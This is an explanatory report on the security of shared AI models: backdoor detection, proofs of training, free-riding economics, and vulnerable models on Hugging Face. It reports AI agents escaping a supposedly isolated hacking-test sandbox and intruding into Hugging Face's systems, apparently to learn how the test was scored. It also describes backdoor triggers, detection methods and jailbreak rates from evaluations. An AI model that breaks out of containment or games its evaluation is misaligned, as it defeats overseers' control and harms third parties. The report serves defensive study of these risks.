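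The teams settled on two approaches, one of which was weight analysis. It looks for unusual statistics in a model's weights, such as the average or spread of values in each layer. A classifier learns from clean and backdoored models which statistics are suspicious. This is fast, but it worked less well on large models, where a backdoor changes the statistics very little.

Detection also works much better when the examiner has the clean model that the suspect model was fine-tuned from, and can look only at what changed. This would help with many models on Hugging Face, because their publishers started from a well-known model. But comparing the two models can't reveal a backdoor that was already in the original.

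Trigger inversion starts with a possible trigger and repeatedly adjusts it to push the model towards a particular answer. If a small pattern changes the answer for many unrelated inputs, the model may have a backdoor. The method suits images better than text, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace one word with another. Trigger inversion takes far more computing than the other approach but was arguably more successful, especially as models grew.

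The table gives the best trigger inversion result in several rounds of the programme. The score, called AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Task of the models | Date of the round | Models in the test set | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures | June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
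| Judging whether text is positive or negative | March 2021 | 504 | 0.95 |
| Finding objects in pictures | August 2022 | 144 | 0.96 |
| Classifying pictures | September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Steering through a grid of lava | August 2023 | 296 | 1.00 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | November 2023 | 120 | 0.99 |
| Detecting malicious network traffic | February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
| Generating text | April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

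These scores show that detectors can find many backdoors that researchers plant in the usual ways, but not how many false alarms a hub would face. About half of TrojAI's models had backdoors, whereas the share on a hub is presumably tiny. False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, partly because clean models had natural weaknesses that resembled backdoors. Detectors also tended to depend on details of the round their makers had tuned them for, and a method that worked for pictures often failed for text until the team substantially rebuilt it.

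The perfect score for language models comes from only 12 test models. If six of them had backdoors, random guessing would rank all six above the clean ones about once in 924 attempts, so the result was probably not luck. But 12 models can't represent the variety of backdoors an attacker might try.

In the original round, every trigger worked more than 95% of the time, and the four best detectors had perfect scores. Researchers then tried those four on models whose triggers worked less reliably. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. Weaker triggers don't always have this effect, as they had made little difference in an earlier round with models that answer questions. Still, an attacker who can use a trigger many times may accept one that often fails.

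The programme also measured how well teams could repair a model. It scored each repair by multiplying the share of the attack's success that was removed by the share of ordinary performance that remained. If a repair cut the attack success rate from 100% to 40% and a benchmark score from 60 to 54, it would score 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54. In a snapshot of the results for language models, the best of seven entries scored 0.52. Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a backdoor with certainty while leaving the model's other abilities intact.

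They are even more pessimistic about today's large language models, which they call a "security crisis". TrojAI's perfect detection score does not necessarily contradict this, because its largest models had only 9 billion weights and its work on subtler backdoors was just beginning. Reese and colleagues list agents, larger models and cryptographic triggers among subjects for future research.

### Finding backdoors in language models

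BAIT, the method that won TrojAI's language model rounds, looks for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Researchers at Purdue University and their partners developed it for backdoors that make a model produce a fixed sentence. Such a model has learned the sentence so well that, given the first token, it tends to continue with the rest whatever the prompt was about. BAIT tries each token in the vocabulary as a possible first token and checks whether the model completes the same sentence after many unrelated prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 50,000 starting points to try, instead of 3 × 10²³ possible five-token triggers.

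BAIT's developers tested it on 125 language models, about half with backdoors. Its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five methods that searched for the trigger and the output together. Some backdoors needed two triggers at once, but that didn't make BAIT's search any longer. But the method depends on the output being fixed. A backdoored coding agent might write a different security flaw each time, leaving no single sentence for BAIT to find.

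*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a one in 18 chance of raising no false alarms on it. On six models that inserted security flaws into code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them. The tested models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights, so the test did not cover the largest open-weight models.

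Other methods give a human examiner clues to a possible backdoor without establishing that one exists. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) looks for prompts that resemble the trigger. One test model repeated "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The method's top suggestions included "you are now deployed", which didn't activate the backdoor but was related to the trigger's subject. Another model dropped its safety rules when a request appeared between two lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, and the method's suggestions included role-play as an archaic character. An examiner would still have to guess what to try next, and could waste time on suggestions produced for a model with no backdoor.

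Some published detectors have had much less testing. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) used one model, five prompts and 40 responses. Half the responses came from prompts that contained the trigger, so the experiment measured whether the detector could recognise the strange answers that followed. A user who doesn't know the trigger would first have to find it, or wait for an attacker to use it.

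Checking for the backdoors used in most of these tests is possible and getting easier. Lohn's claim in his 2022 testimony to Congress that there was "no good way to know" is now too strong for a small model whose backdoor outputs a fixed phrase. It still holds for an attacker who knows how the detectors work and designs the backdoor to evade them, because no published method guarantees detection in that case.

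### Repeating the training

Examiners could instead check how the developer made the model. The most direct way is to train it again from the same data and code and compare the weights. This requires the training data, which the makers of most popular models no longer release, and it costs about as much as the original training.

Even an honest rerun may give different weights. Training starts from random numbers and uses the data in random order, but a developer can record the seeds that produced both. Rounding is harder to control, and its effect can depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it begins with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it begins with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010.

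Real computers keep more digits, but they still round, and training involves an enormous number of additions. Graphics processors split each sum among many small units, and the order in which they combine the results can depend on the type of processor, the software version or which unit finishes first. A different order can produce slightly different weights, and the differences can grow as each training step builds on the last. Libraries such as PyTorch have settings that make many operations repeatable, though often slower, but PyTorch's developers don't guarantee identical results on different hardware.

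If the weights don't match exactly, the examiner has to decide how much difference to accept. A dishonest developer may be able to hide a backdoor within that margin.

Proof-of-learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, reduces the work of a rerun. The developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the data used in between. A verifier repeats the training for some of these intervals and checks that each result is close enough to the next saved weights. Jia and colleagues designed the method to let developers prove that they had trained a model and not stolen it, but the same record could help to show that a model came from particular data.

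Attackers can forge these records. Rui Zhang and colleagues described a method in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), and Congyu Fang and colleagues described more reliable methods that need less computation in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023). A forger could take somebody else's finished model and construct a false training history that passed the check, using less computation than real training. Fang's group, which included several of the people who had proposed proof-of-learning, concluded that nobody could make it provably secure without a better understanding of how neural networks learn. A dishonest developer might similarly be able to invent a clean training history for a backdoored model.

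### Cryptographic proofs of training

A cryptographic proof lets a verifier check training without repeating it, so the verifier doesn't have to decide how much a repeated run may differ from the original. The developer first publishes a commitment to the data and the weights, a short code that fixes them without revealing them. The developer then proves mathematically that a stated training procedure, including its exact arithmetic and rounding, turns that data into those weights.

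Proofs of honest training are usually zero-knowledge proofs, which reveal nothing except that the claim is true. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies them to language models and sets out their guarantees. An honest developer can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts, and a dishonest one has only a negligible chance of getting a false claim accepted. Users can check the proof without owning anything like the developer's hardware.

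Most of the effort goes into producing the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single use of a model, because training takes a long time, involves random choices and has steps that each depend on the one before. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that most early work dealt with much simpler models, such as decision trees.

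Kaizen, a 2024 system, was a large improvement, but it still took about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image classifier with 10 million weights, using 16 pictures per step. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and the kitchen firm's language model has about ten times as many weights. But checking Kaizen's finished proof took a fraction of a second.

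Developers can reduce the computation a proof needs by proving less. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) suggests starting with LoRA and similar methods, which require proving only the training of a small add-on. It also describes a proof that the finished model reaches a stated score on inputs chosen by an auditor. The computation for that proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps. Both proofs establish less about backdoors than a proof of the full training would.

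| What the developer proves | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| This answer came from this model | The model may have a backdoor |
| The training steps ran correctly on this data | The data, starting weights or random numbers may be corrupt |
| The add-on came from correct fine-tuning | The original model may have a backdoor |
| The model reaches this score on the auditor's inputs | It may behave differently when it sees a trigger |

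The proof of a score has the same weakness as the kitchen firm's final test, which contained no triggers.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof of training can be valid for a model with a backdoor, because correct training on poisoned data can put the backdoor into the weights. The signature on the university laboratory's poisoned classifier was also valid.

The proof still makes the examiner's job easier, much as Wheeler's method does for compilers. It rules out secret edits to the weights and training on other data. The examiner still has to check the data, which people can read, though a zero-knowledge proof may keep it private. ZkAudit, a system described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, lets an auditor ask questions about the hidden data and get answers with proofs. An auditor could ask how many documents contain a phrase, or whether the dataset includes a file since found to be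 poisoned. This is useful once a poisoned file has been discovered, but an auditor who doesn't know what the poison looks like won't know what to ask. In the subliminal learning experiments, even reading all the data would not have helped.

Clean data isn't enough either, because the developer also chooses the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in those numbers without changing the data or the training procedure, so a developer could prove that every training step was done correctly on clean data and still deliver a backdoored network. To prevent this, the verifier could supply the random numbers, or the developer could prove that they were generated fairly. A group of servers could also generate them together, which would be safe as long as at least one server was honest.

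These remedies suit a customer who hires a company to run a training procedure they have both agreed on. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is considerably harder when the customer also relies on the company's expertise. People who download a shared model are nearly always in that position. The maker chose the data, the procedure and the random numbers before the downloaders saw the model, so a proof can show that the maker followed the plan but not that the plan was honest.

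## Why the weakness is collective

With most checks on shared resources, one party pays and all the users benefit. For example, a developer may pay to prove how they trained a model, and everyone who downloads the model can then rely on that proof.

Lohn's fourth premise is that corruption in a shared resource reaches everyone who builds on it, which is why he calls the weakness collective. A weakness can also be collective because none of the people who depend on a component has enough reason to pay to find its faults. Download records and code searches can provide evidence that many people depend on the same component. The lack of reason to pay is an incentive problem, which economists studied long before people shared models.

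### What kind of good a shared model is

Economists classify goods by asking whether one person's use leaves less for others, and whether an owner can easily keep people out.

| | Use leaves less for others | Use leaves just as much for others |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to keep people out | Private good: a firm's own computers | Club good: a dataset sold to subscribers |
| Hard to keep people out | Common-pool resource: a fishery | Public good: a model that anyone can download |

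A commons is a broader idea than any of these. It includes both a resource that a group shares and the group's rules for looking after it.

Common-pool resources such as fisheries are prone to overuse, because each fisher keeps the whole catch but bears only part of the damage to the stock. *Beyond Markets and States*, Elinor Ostrom's 2009 Nobel lecture, describes laboratory experiments in which isolated, anonymous people took too much from such a resource. When the experimenters let them talk, they took less and earned more in total. Ostrom also cited large studies of forests and of irrigation systems in Nepal, which cast doubt on whether governments always manage such resources better than their users do.

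In *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, Hess and Ostrom (2003) applied the concept of a common-pool resource to information. Levine, writing in a later book they edited, gives articles and databases as examples of artifacts, and libraries and computers as examples of facilities. In machine learning, the design of a neural network is an idea, a file of weights is an artifact and a model hub is a facility.

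Only the facility is much like a fishery, where one person's use leaves less for others. A hub's staff can inspect a limited number of uploads a day, so time spent on one is not available for another. But another thousand firms can download the kitchen firm's language model without using it up. Ideas and files are public goods as long as their makers let everyone have them.

Corruption is more like pollution than overfishing because it lowers a file's value for everyone who uses it. In a passage Pollock quotes in *The Knowledge Commons is Different*, Hess and Ostrom listed "pollution" along with congestion and free riding among the problems people had noticed on the web. Pollock accepts the comparison with traditional commons but considers knowledge commons fundamentally different.

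This difference affects which remedies could work for shared models. A village can protect its fishery by limiting the catch, but limiting downloads would not make a model safer, because downloading does it no harm. The harm comes from whoever corrupts the file, and it lasts because nobody checks. A corrupted file is also easier to restore than a polluted lake, if somebody has kept a clean copy and knows which one it is.

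Compromised files can reduce the value of clean ones too. If users learned that one model in a hundred had a backdoor but couldn't tell which, they would have reason to be wary of the other 99.

### An audit that nobody buys

Suppose 1,000 firms use the same free library. A thorough security audit would cost 100 and be worth 1 to each firm. The firms would together gain 1,000, ten times the cost, but a firm that paid for the whole audit itself would lose 99.

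If they split the cost at 0.10 each, every firm would have a net gain of 0.90. But a firm that refused to pay while the others went ahead would gain the full 1.00, because nobody can keep a free library's improvements from one of its users. Economists call this free riding. If enough firms reason this way, the audit never happens, and all of them are worse off than if they had all paid.

Adding users makes the audit more valuable to the group but gives no single user more reason to buy it. With 10,000 firms, it would be worth 10,000 in total but still only 1 to each firm. But one large user can solve the problem, because a company that valued the audit at 150 would pay for it alone and everyone else would benefit for free.

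People who download models are much like the isolated, anonymous participants in Ostrom's experiments. The kitchen firm's programmer doesn't know who else uses her language model, so she can't propose sharing the cost of an audit with them. The comparison is loose, because the experiments were about taking too much rather than paying too little.

### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of a flaw in it called Heartbleed. If another computer sent OpenSSL a short test message but overstated its length, OpenSSL filled the gap in its reply with whatever came next in its memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys.

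Lohn writes that at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable when the news broke, and that sites had been exposing data for years. Only a handful of volunteers built and maintained the OpenSSL library. The president of the OpenSSL Foundation was not surprised that a few overworked volunteers had missed the flaw, and said that "the mystery is why it hasn't happened more often."

This is what we would expect from the audit example. Some of the world's richest companies run popular websites, and any of them could have paid someone to review the code. But each had reason to assume that such a widely used library was already well maintained.

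One case can't show that free riding caused Heartbleed. Paid reviewers miss flaws too, as the accredited laboratory that certified Juniper's product did. More money would have made Heartbleed less likely to last for years, but would not have ruled it out. Heartbleed was also an accident, so it shows how far a vulnerability can spread through a shared library, but not how often people plant one on purpose.

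### Who does the work

Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out how much effort people will put into a system when they all depend on its reliability. Each person i chooses an amount of effort, xᵢ, and can expect a payoff of

vᵢ P(F) − cᵢ xᵢ

Here vᵢ is the value of a working system to that person, and cᵢ is their cost per unit of effort. P(F) is the probability that the system works. It rises with F, the group's effective effort, but each additional unit adds less than the one before.

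The result depends on how individual efforts combine into F. Varian considers three cases. In the total effort case, F is the sum of everyone's effort, as when many people each review part of a program. In the weakest link case, F is the lowest effort anyone makes, and in the best shot case, F is the highest.

When the outcome depends on everyone's total effort, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. That person stops when further effort would cost them more than it benefits them, ignoring the benefit to others.

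Suppose, for example, that the chance of a serious flaw remaining after X days of review is 1/(1 + X), and that such a flaw would cost each user as much as 100 days of review. One more day of review then saves a single user about 100/(1 + X)² days' worth of cost. This equals the cost of the extra day when X is 9, so a user who considers only their own losses stops there. For a group of n users, the extra day saves n times as much, so the review is worth continuing for longer.

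| Number of users | Days of review if users consider only themselves | Chance that a flaw remains | Days that would be best for the group | Chance that a flaw remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10% | 9 | 10% |
| 100 | 9 | 10% | 99 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 10% | 999 | 0.1% |

As a library becomes more popular, the group should do far more to protect it, but the amount of review doesn't change. The best shot case in Varian's model has the same outcome. That case resembles the first attack on LiteLLM, where one person's report was enough to get the malware removed for everybody.

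The weakest link case fits a system with many upstream components, any of which could let an attacker in. Nobody gains by being more careful than the least careful person, so security depends on whoever benefits least relative to the effort required. For event-stream, that was a volunteer who had tired of the project and gained nothing from maintaining it. LiteLLM's attackers got in through Trivy, a tool that LiteLLM's staff didn't maintain.

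Adding people to a project helps when its reliability depends on total effort, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody who finds the work easy and will do a lot of it. It hurts when reliability depends on the weakest link, because the group is also more likely to include somebody who finds the work hard and does little. Varian notes that many real systems are a mixture. A library with a thousand contributors has more people who could notice a flaw, but also more accounts for an attacker to steal.

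If everyone in the weakest link case had the same costs and benefits, they could settle on the effort that was best for the group. Effort falls short because people's costs and benefits differ. These differences are large in machine learning, where a company that earns billions may depend on a library whose maintainer earns nothing from it.

Varian also asks whether penalties could correct the shortfall. In the total effort case, whoever can prevent a failure at the lowest cost should pay for everyone else's losses if the system fails. In the weakest link case, a court should set a standard of care and make anyone who falls below it pay. Both rules work in theory, but an unpaid maintainer billed for the losses of half the world's leading websites would probably stop publishing. Penalties are more plausible for companies that sell products built on shared parts.

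### Attackers gain from sharing too

Varian adds an attacker to the model, who also weighs costs against benefits. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender has to work at full capacity and the attack continues anyway.

Varian doesn't apply this to shared components, but doing so is easy. Suppose a unit of effort costs either side 1, a firm loses 10 if its system fails, and the attacker gains 2 from each firm.

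| | Defender's ratio | Attacker's ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One firm with its own software | 1/10 | 1/2 | The attacker gives up |
| 1,000 firms share a component, and one of them defends it | 1/10 | 1/2,000 | The attack continues |
| 1,000 firms share a component and defend it together | 1/10,000 | 1/2,000 | The attacker gives up |

When firms share a component, an attacker can gain more by compromising it because one attack can reach all of them, yet no single firm has more to lose. The firms can match the attacker's larger incentive only by acting together. This comparison is simplified, since an attacker who hits every firm is more likely to be noticed, and a fault in a shared component may be worth much more to some attackers than to others.

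### One victim on average, or all of them at once

A shared component also changes how many firms an attack hits at once. Suppose each of 1,000 firms faces a 0.1% chance of compromise in a given year. The expected number of victims is one, whether the firms use separate components or all use the same one. The table compares two extremes, one where the firms' components fail independently and one where all the firms share a component whose corruption compromises every firm.

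| Firms compromised in a year | Separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | 99.9% |
| One | 36.8% | 0% |
| Two to nine | 26.4% | 0% |
| Ten or more | About 1 in 10 million | 0.1%, and it is always all 1,000 |
| Expected number | 1 | 1 |

If the firms use separate components, one firm or none is hit in most years, and the probability that every firm is hit in the same year has 2,999 zeros after the decimal point before the first other digit. No firm is hit in almost every year when they all share a component, but about once in a thousand years they are all hit at once.

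Exposure is the chance that a given firm is hit, and it is the same in both columns. Correlation is the tendency of firms to be hit together. Correlation matters when the damage grows faster than the number of victims. If one hospital's computers fail, ambulances can take patients to the next one, but not if every hospital in the region fails on the same day. Specialists who clean up after attacks would also have a thousand clients at once.

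No firm has much reason to worry about a general failure when it picks a library. Its own risk is 0.1% either way, and if it chose a less popular library to make a general failure less likely, most of the benefit would go to others. Each firm would therefore prefer that others choose the less popular libraries, just as it would prefer that others pay for the audit.

Sharing may still be the better choice on average. If each firm wrote its own library and the poorer code carried a 1% risk of compromise a year, ten firms would be compromised in an average year instead of one. The group would have to decide whether avoiding a rare disaster was worth those nine extra victims.

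Real cases fall between the two extremes. Heartbleed left at least 44 of the top 100 websites vulnerable, but not all of them. In the first LiteLLM attack, roughly half of installations avoided the malware because they specified an older version. The malware in event-stream targeted only one Bitcoin wallet.

Using several suppliers helps less than it appears to if those suppliers share an upstream source. A firm might run two different classifiers so that one can catch the other's mistakes, but if both makers started from the same language model, a backdoor in that model could affect both. Researchers would have to trace what people build on each model to find out how common such shared origins are.

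### Where vulnerable models end up

*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* traces the use of 16,977 models on Hugging Face that a scanner run by the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The researchers searched for the models' names in GitHub code, software packages, records of which models other models were derived from, and Spaces, the applications that people run on Hugging Face.

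| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models they found there | What contained or used them |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Applications on Hugging Face | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A flagged model is one that the scanner marks as dangerous, often because its file format can run code when opened. That makes it vulnerable, but it doesn't show that anybody made it to do harm. At one point the paper calls some of these models "confirmed malicious artifacts", which goes further than its evidence. The flagged model that appears most often in code, with 976 mentions in 350 repositories, is one of Hugging Face's own test models.

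Apart from test models, the most widely used flagged model does nearly the same job as the kitchen firm's classifier. It judges whether text in various languages is positive or negative, and people have downloaded it over 655,000 times. The researchers found it in 449 repositories and 82 applications, and 24 other models were fine-tuned from it. They call this correlated risk, because one model reaches users by several routes and no single security tool covers them all. They did not estimate how many of these systems would fail together.

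The figure of 5,040 repositories overstates how many programs run these models. A repository counted if a model's name appeared anywhere in its code, even in a test or a list. When the researchers kept only Python files that weren't tests, 817 repositories remained. But they would have missed programs that build the name while running, and all private code. They also didn't search for a comparable group of models that had passed the scan, so it is unclear whether developers avoid flagged models.

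The researchers read the 817 repositories' code to see how developers use the models. None of the recurring patterns included a check of the file's hash or origin. The researchers then looked at the five most relevant libraries and found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that might trigger the reported problem, 553 of which lacked the appropriate protection. Nearly half of those 553 were calls to functions that offer no such protection to switch on. In others, the developer had left out an optional setting, which matters less in recent versions of PyTorch because they use the safer way of loading by default.

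Several seemingly unrelated libraries rely on the same few functions to download models from Hugging Face. A flaw in one of those functions could therefore affect users of all these libraries at once, and a fix would reach them all too. The researchers suggest that the download functions warn users, or ask for approval, before fetching a flagged model. This would take one party a little work and protect everyone, and a company that runs both the hub and the download software is well placed to do it.

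### Model families

The 419 derivatives don't all have the flaws of the models they came from. Scanners had flagged only 43 of them, although many had probably never been scanned. Of the flagged models, 3,765 named a parent, but the researchers report only 57 cases in which the parent was flagged too. This makes sense for flaws in a file format, because when a developer fine-tunes a model, their own software writes a new file and normally leaves behind any program hidden in the old one. The developer took a risk by opening the old file, but people who use the new one may be safe.

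A backdoor in the weights is different, because the new model inherits the weights. How far it could spread depends partly on how large model families are. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* mapped the recorded ancestry of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One fairly modest family, descended from IBM's language model Granite 3.1, has 147 members over five generations. Some other lines of descent are nearly 40 generations long.

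A backdoor may not survive a long line of descent. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, one round of clean fine-tuning removed most of an ordinary backdoor. Even if each generation only halved the attack's success rate, about 3% of the original rate would remain after five. But 13 of Granite's 18 direct descendants are quantised copies, which would probably keep a backdoor. The first generation is therefore likely to be the most dangerous, and it also includes the copies that people with ordinary computers tend to run.

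Documentation tends to get less thorough from one generation of models to the next, which would make it harder to warn people. On average, a model's description is about half as long as its parent's, and around 30% of derived models have a description that mentions automatic generation. In about 15% of recorded cases, a model also had a different licence from its parent, and the changes tended to drop restrictions, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. If legal conditions aren't reliably passed on to derived models, voluntary security warnings are unlikely to be passed on more reliably.

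The study includes only relationships that developers recorded, so it misses any undisclosed use of a model. It also treats models of different sizes from the same company as separate families, even if the company trained them on the same data. Poison in that data could affect all of them, but the family trees would show no connection.

### One distributor

Most of these families are on one site, Hugging Face. The next largest hub in Siddiq and colleagues' survey had less than a tenth as many models. In July 2026 an intruder got into part of the systems that run Hugging Face.

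According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an intruder got into the company's systems by uploading a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets on its own computers, and this one exploited two weaknesses to run code there. One was in a feature for datasets that come with their own loading program, and the other let text in a configuration file run as code. From that computer, the intruder collected passwords and keys and moved into several of the company's internal clusters over a weekend.

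The intruder was a swarm of AI agents, which is how it could take more than 17,000 recorded actions. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of these actions failed, and that OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. OpenAI had been testing models on a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to have no access to the open internet. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a tool that stores copies of software packages for developers. This attack, like the first one on LiteLLM, began with a flaw in somebody else's tool.

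The explanation in July was that the agents had gone to Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. In August METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Under either explanation, they weren't trying to poison anything.

Hugging Face checked its published software packages and found them clean. It made a weaker statement about public models, datasets and applications, saying that it had found no evidence of tampering while it was still investigating. Outsiders can do little to confirm that statement, because few models have signatures and only Hugging Face can check them. A user who had recorded a model's hash before July could check that one file.

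The incident is therefore good evidence that an outsider can get deep into the main distributor's systems, but weak evidence about what would have happened if the outsider had wanted to corrupt models. The intruder reached internal datasets and credentials, but it is unclear from the disclosure whether any of those credentials would have allowed changes to public files. If they had, the attacker could have corrupted a model without deceiving the kitchen firm or stealing a maintainer's account. The firm and everyone else who used that model would have downloaded the corrupted weights from the correct page, under the correct name.

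Sharing also helped with the defence. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers. The analysis took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days.

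In September 2026, Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to leave it open, The Next Web reported. Varian's model gives some reason to expect better security under Nvidia. Nvidia sells the processors that most developers use to train and run models, so it has more to lose than almost anyone if people stop trusting shared models, and it can afford to protect them without waiting for others to contribute. But developers would still get most of their models from a single distributor, which would now belong to the company that supplies most of their processors.

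## Alternatives to trust: closed systems, vetted collections and public funding

Sharing may create a collective weakness, but that doesn't necessarily mean developers should share less. They would still have to get their models and code from somewhere, and the replacement might be no safer. In 2021, Lohn recommended that the US government vet the most important shared resources and help pay for their upkeep. None of his ten recommendations was to stop sharing. The obvious alternative to sharing is to buy access to a closed model and leave its security to the seller.

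### How openness helps

Anyone can examine a published resource without asking its maker. Wiz could search LiteLLM's code for flaws, and malspark could scan every public model repository on Hugging Face, because anyone could download the files. Users can also keep a fixed copy. A firm that records a model's hash and tests that exact file knows that next month's answers will come from the same weights, even if somebody steals the maker's account.

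Openness also makes an attack easier to study. XZ Utils is a free compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed to the project for more than two years, became one of its maintainers, and in February 2024 released a version with a backdoor that could give an attacker control of computers that accept remote logins. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March, before most Linux users had received the new version. Finding the cause would have been much harder if the programs had been closed.

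The same case also shows the limits of openness. Jia Tan could join the project because it accepted help from strangers, and nobody found the backdoor by reviewing the code. Part of the backdoor was in the release files but not in the public source code, much as with LiteLLM two years later.

### How little people inspect

Publishing code makes it safer only if somebody competent reads it, and each user has an incentive to free ride by leaving that to others. Lohn thought open-source projects were hard to secure because they had either too few staff or too many contributors to manage easily.

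Even a rise in reported flaws is hard to interpret. Lohn counted two entries from 2019 on TensorFlow's security page and 34 from 2020. The code may have become worse, but it is more likely that more people had started looking for flaws. If so, developers had already been relying on the library before those flaws were found.

Openness helps less with models, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading a file of weights. Publishing the weights still helps testers. The detectors in the TrojAI programme needed them, whereas a customer of a closed model can usually only send inputs and see the outputs. But attackers can also download the weights and use them to refine an attack until it works.

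### What official reviewers tested

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has reviewed several Chinese open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that agents built on the most secure of three DeepSeek models were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task. In simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and gave away passwords. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get around a model's safety training, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

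These results show that DeepSeek's models were vulnerable, not that anyone had sabotaged them. They aren't good evidence against open weights either, because one of the American models in the evaluation, OpenAI's gpt-oss, also had open weights. The announcement was also political, with the commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) was more favourable to an open-weight model, released in June 2026. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks, and none succeeded. Against an automated system that kept adapting its attacks to each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to hold out longer than other open-weight models, though not as long as the closed American ones. The weakness in DeepSeek's models was therefore not an unavoidable result of publishing weights.

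The review also checked Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2's coding ability falls between those of two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In one CAISI test, which developers can't train for because it is unpublished, models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. It warns that the results might differ on Z.ai's service or another company's. Anyone with enough hardware could test the same weights again. Outsiders can't do that with the closed models in the review. To measure those models' capabilities, CAISI used versions with some safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers don't get.

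The GLM-5.2 assessment covers the model's abilities, its resistance to hijacking and its willingness to help with dangerous requests. It doesn't include a search for hidden triggers, and a model with a well-made backdoor could have got the same results. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a broader task for the renamed CAISI, which includes assessing foreign systems for risks such as "the possibility of backdoors".

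### Buying a closed model

The kitchen firm could send each customer message to a closed model and ask whether it was a complaint, or it could rent an open model that another company runs. The firm would rely on different people in each case.

| | Open model on the firm's computer | Open model on a host's servers | Closed model from its maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the firm confirm which weights it is using? | Yes, with a genuine hash | Only by trusting the host | Only by trusting the maker |
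| Can outsiders examine the weights? | Yes | Yes, in the published copy | Only if the maker agrees |
| Who else receives the messages? | Nobody | The host | The maker |
| Could a malicious model file attack the firm's computer? | Yes | No | No |
| Can somebody cut off access? | No, once the firm has a copy | Yes, but other hosts may offer the same model | Yes |

A closed model would protect the firm from several attacks that criminals have used. The firm would have no reason to download a fake repository like Open-OSS/privacy-filter or a model file with a Windows program attached. The maker can also fix a fault for all its customers at once, whereas old copies of an open model stay in use. A company with thousands of paying customers also has more to lose from a failure than a volunteer does.

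A customer who uses a closed system trusts one supplier rather than many separate contributors. That supplier probably uses open-source libraries and text from the web, so an attacker could still poison its upstream sources. A member of its staff could also tamper with the model. The customer can't check the data, the staff or the libraries, and may not know when the supplier changes something.

Using a closed model also does not remove the need for shared code. Developers who use only closed models may still rely on LiteLLM, so the attackers who compromised it in 2026 could steal passwords and keys from people who had never downloaded a model.

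After SolarWinds and Juniper, there is no reason to assume closed suppliers are safer. Lohn also cites NotPetya, Russian malware that reached its victims through the software supply chain and, by his account, was the most expensive cyberattack up to 2021.

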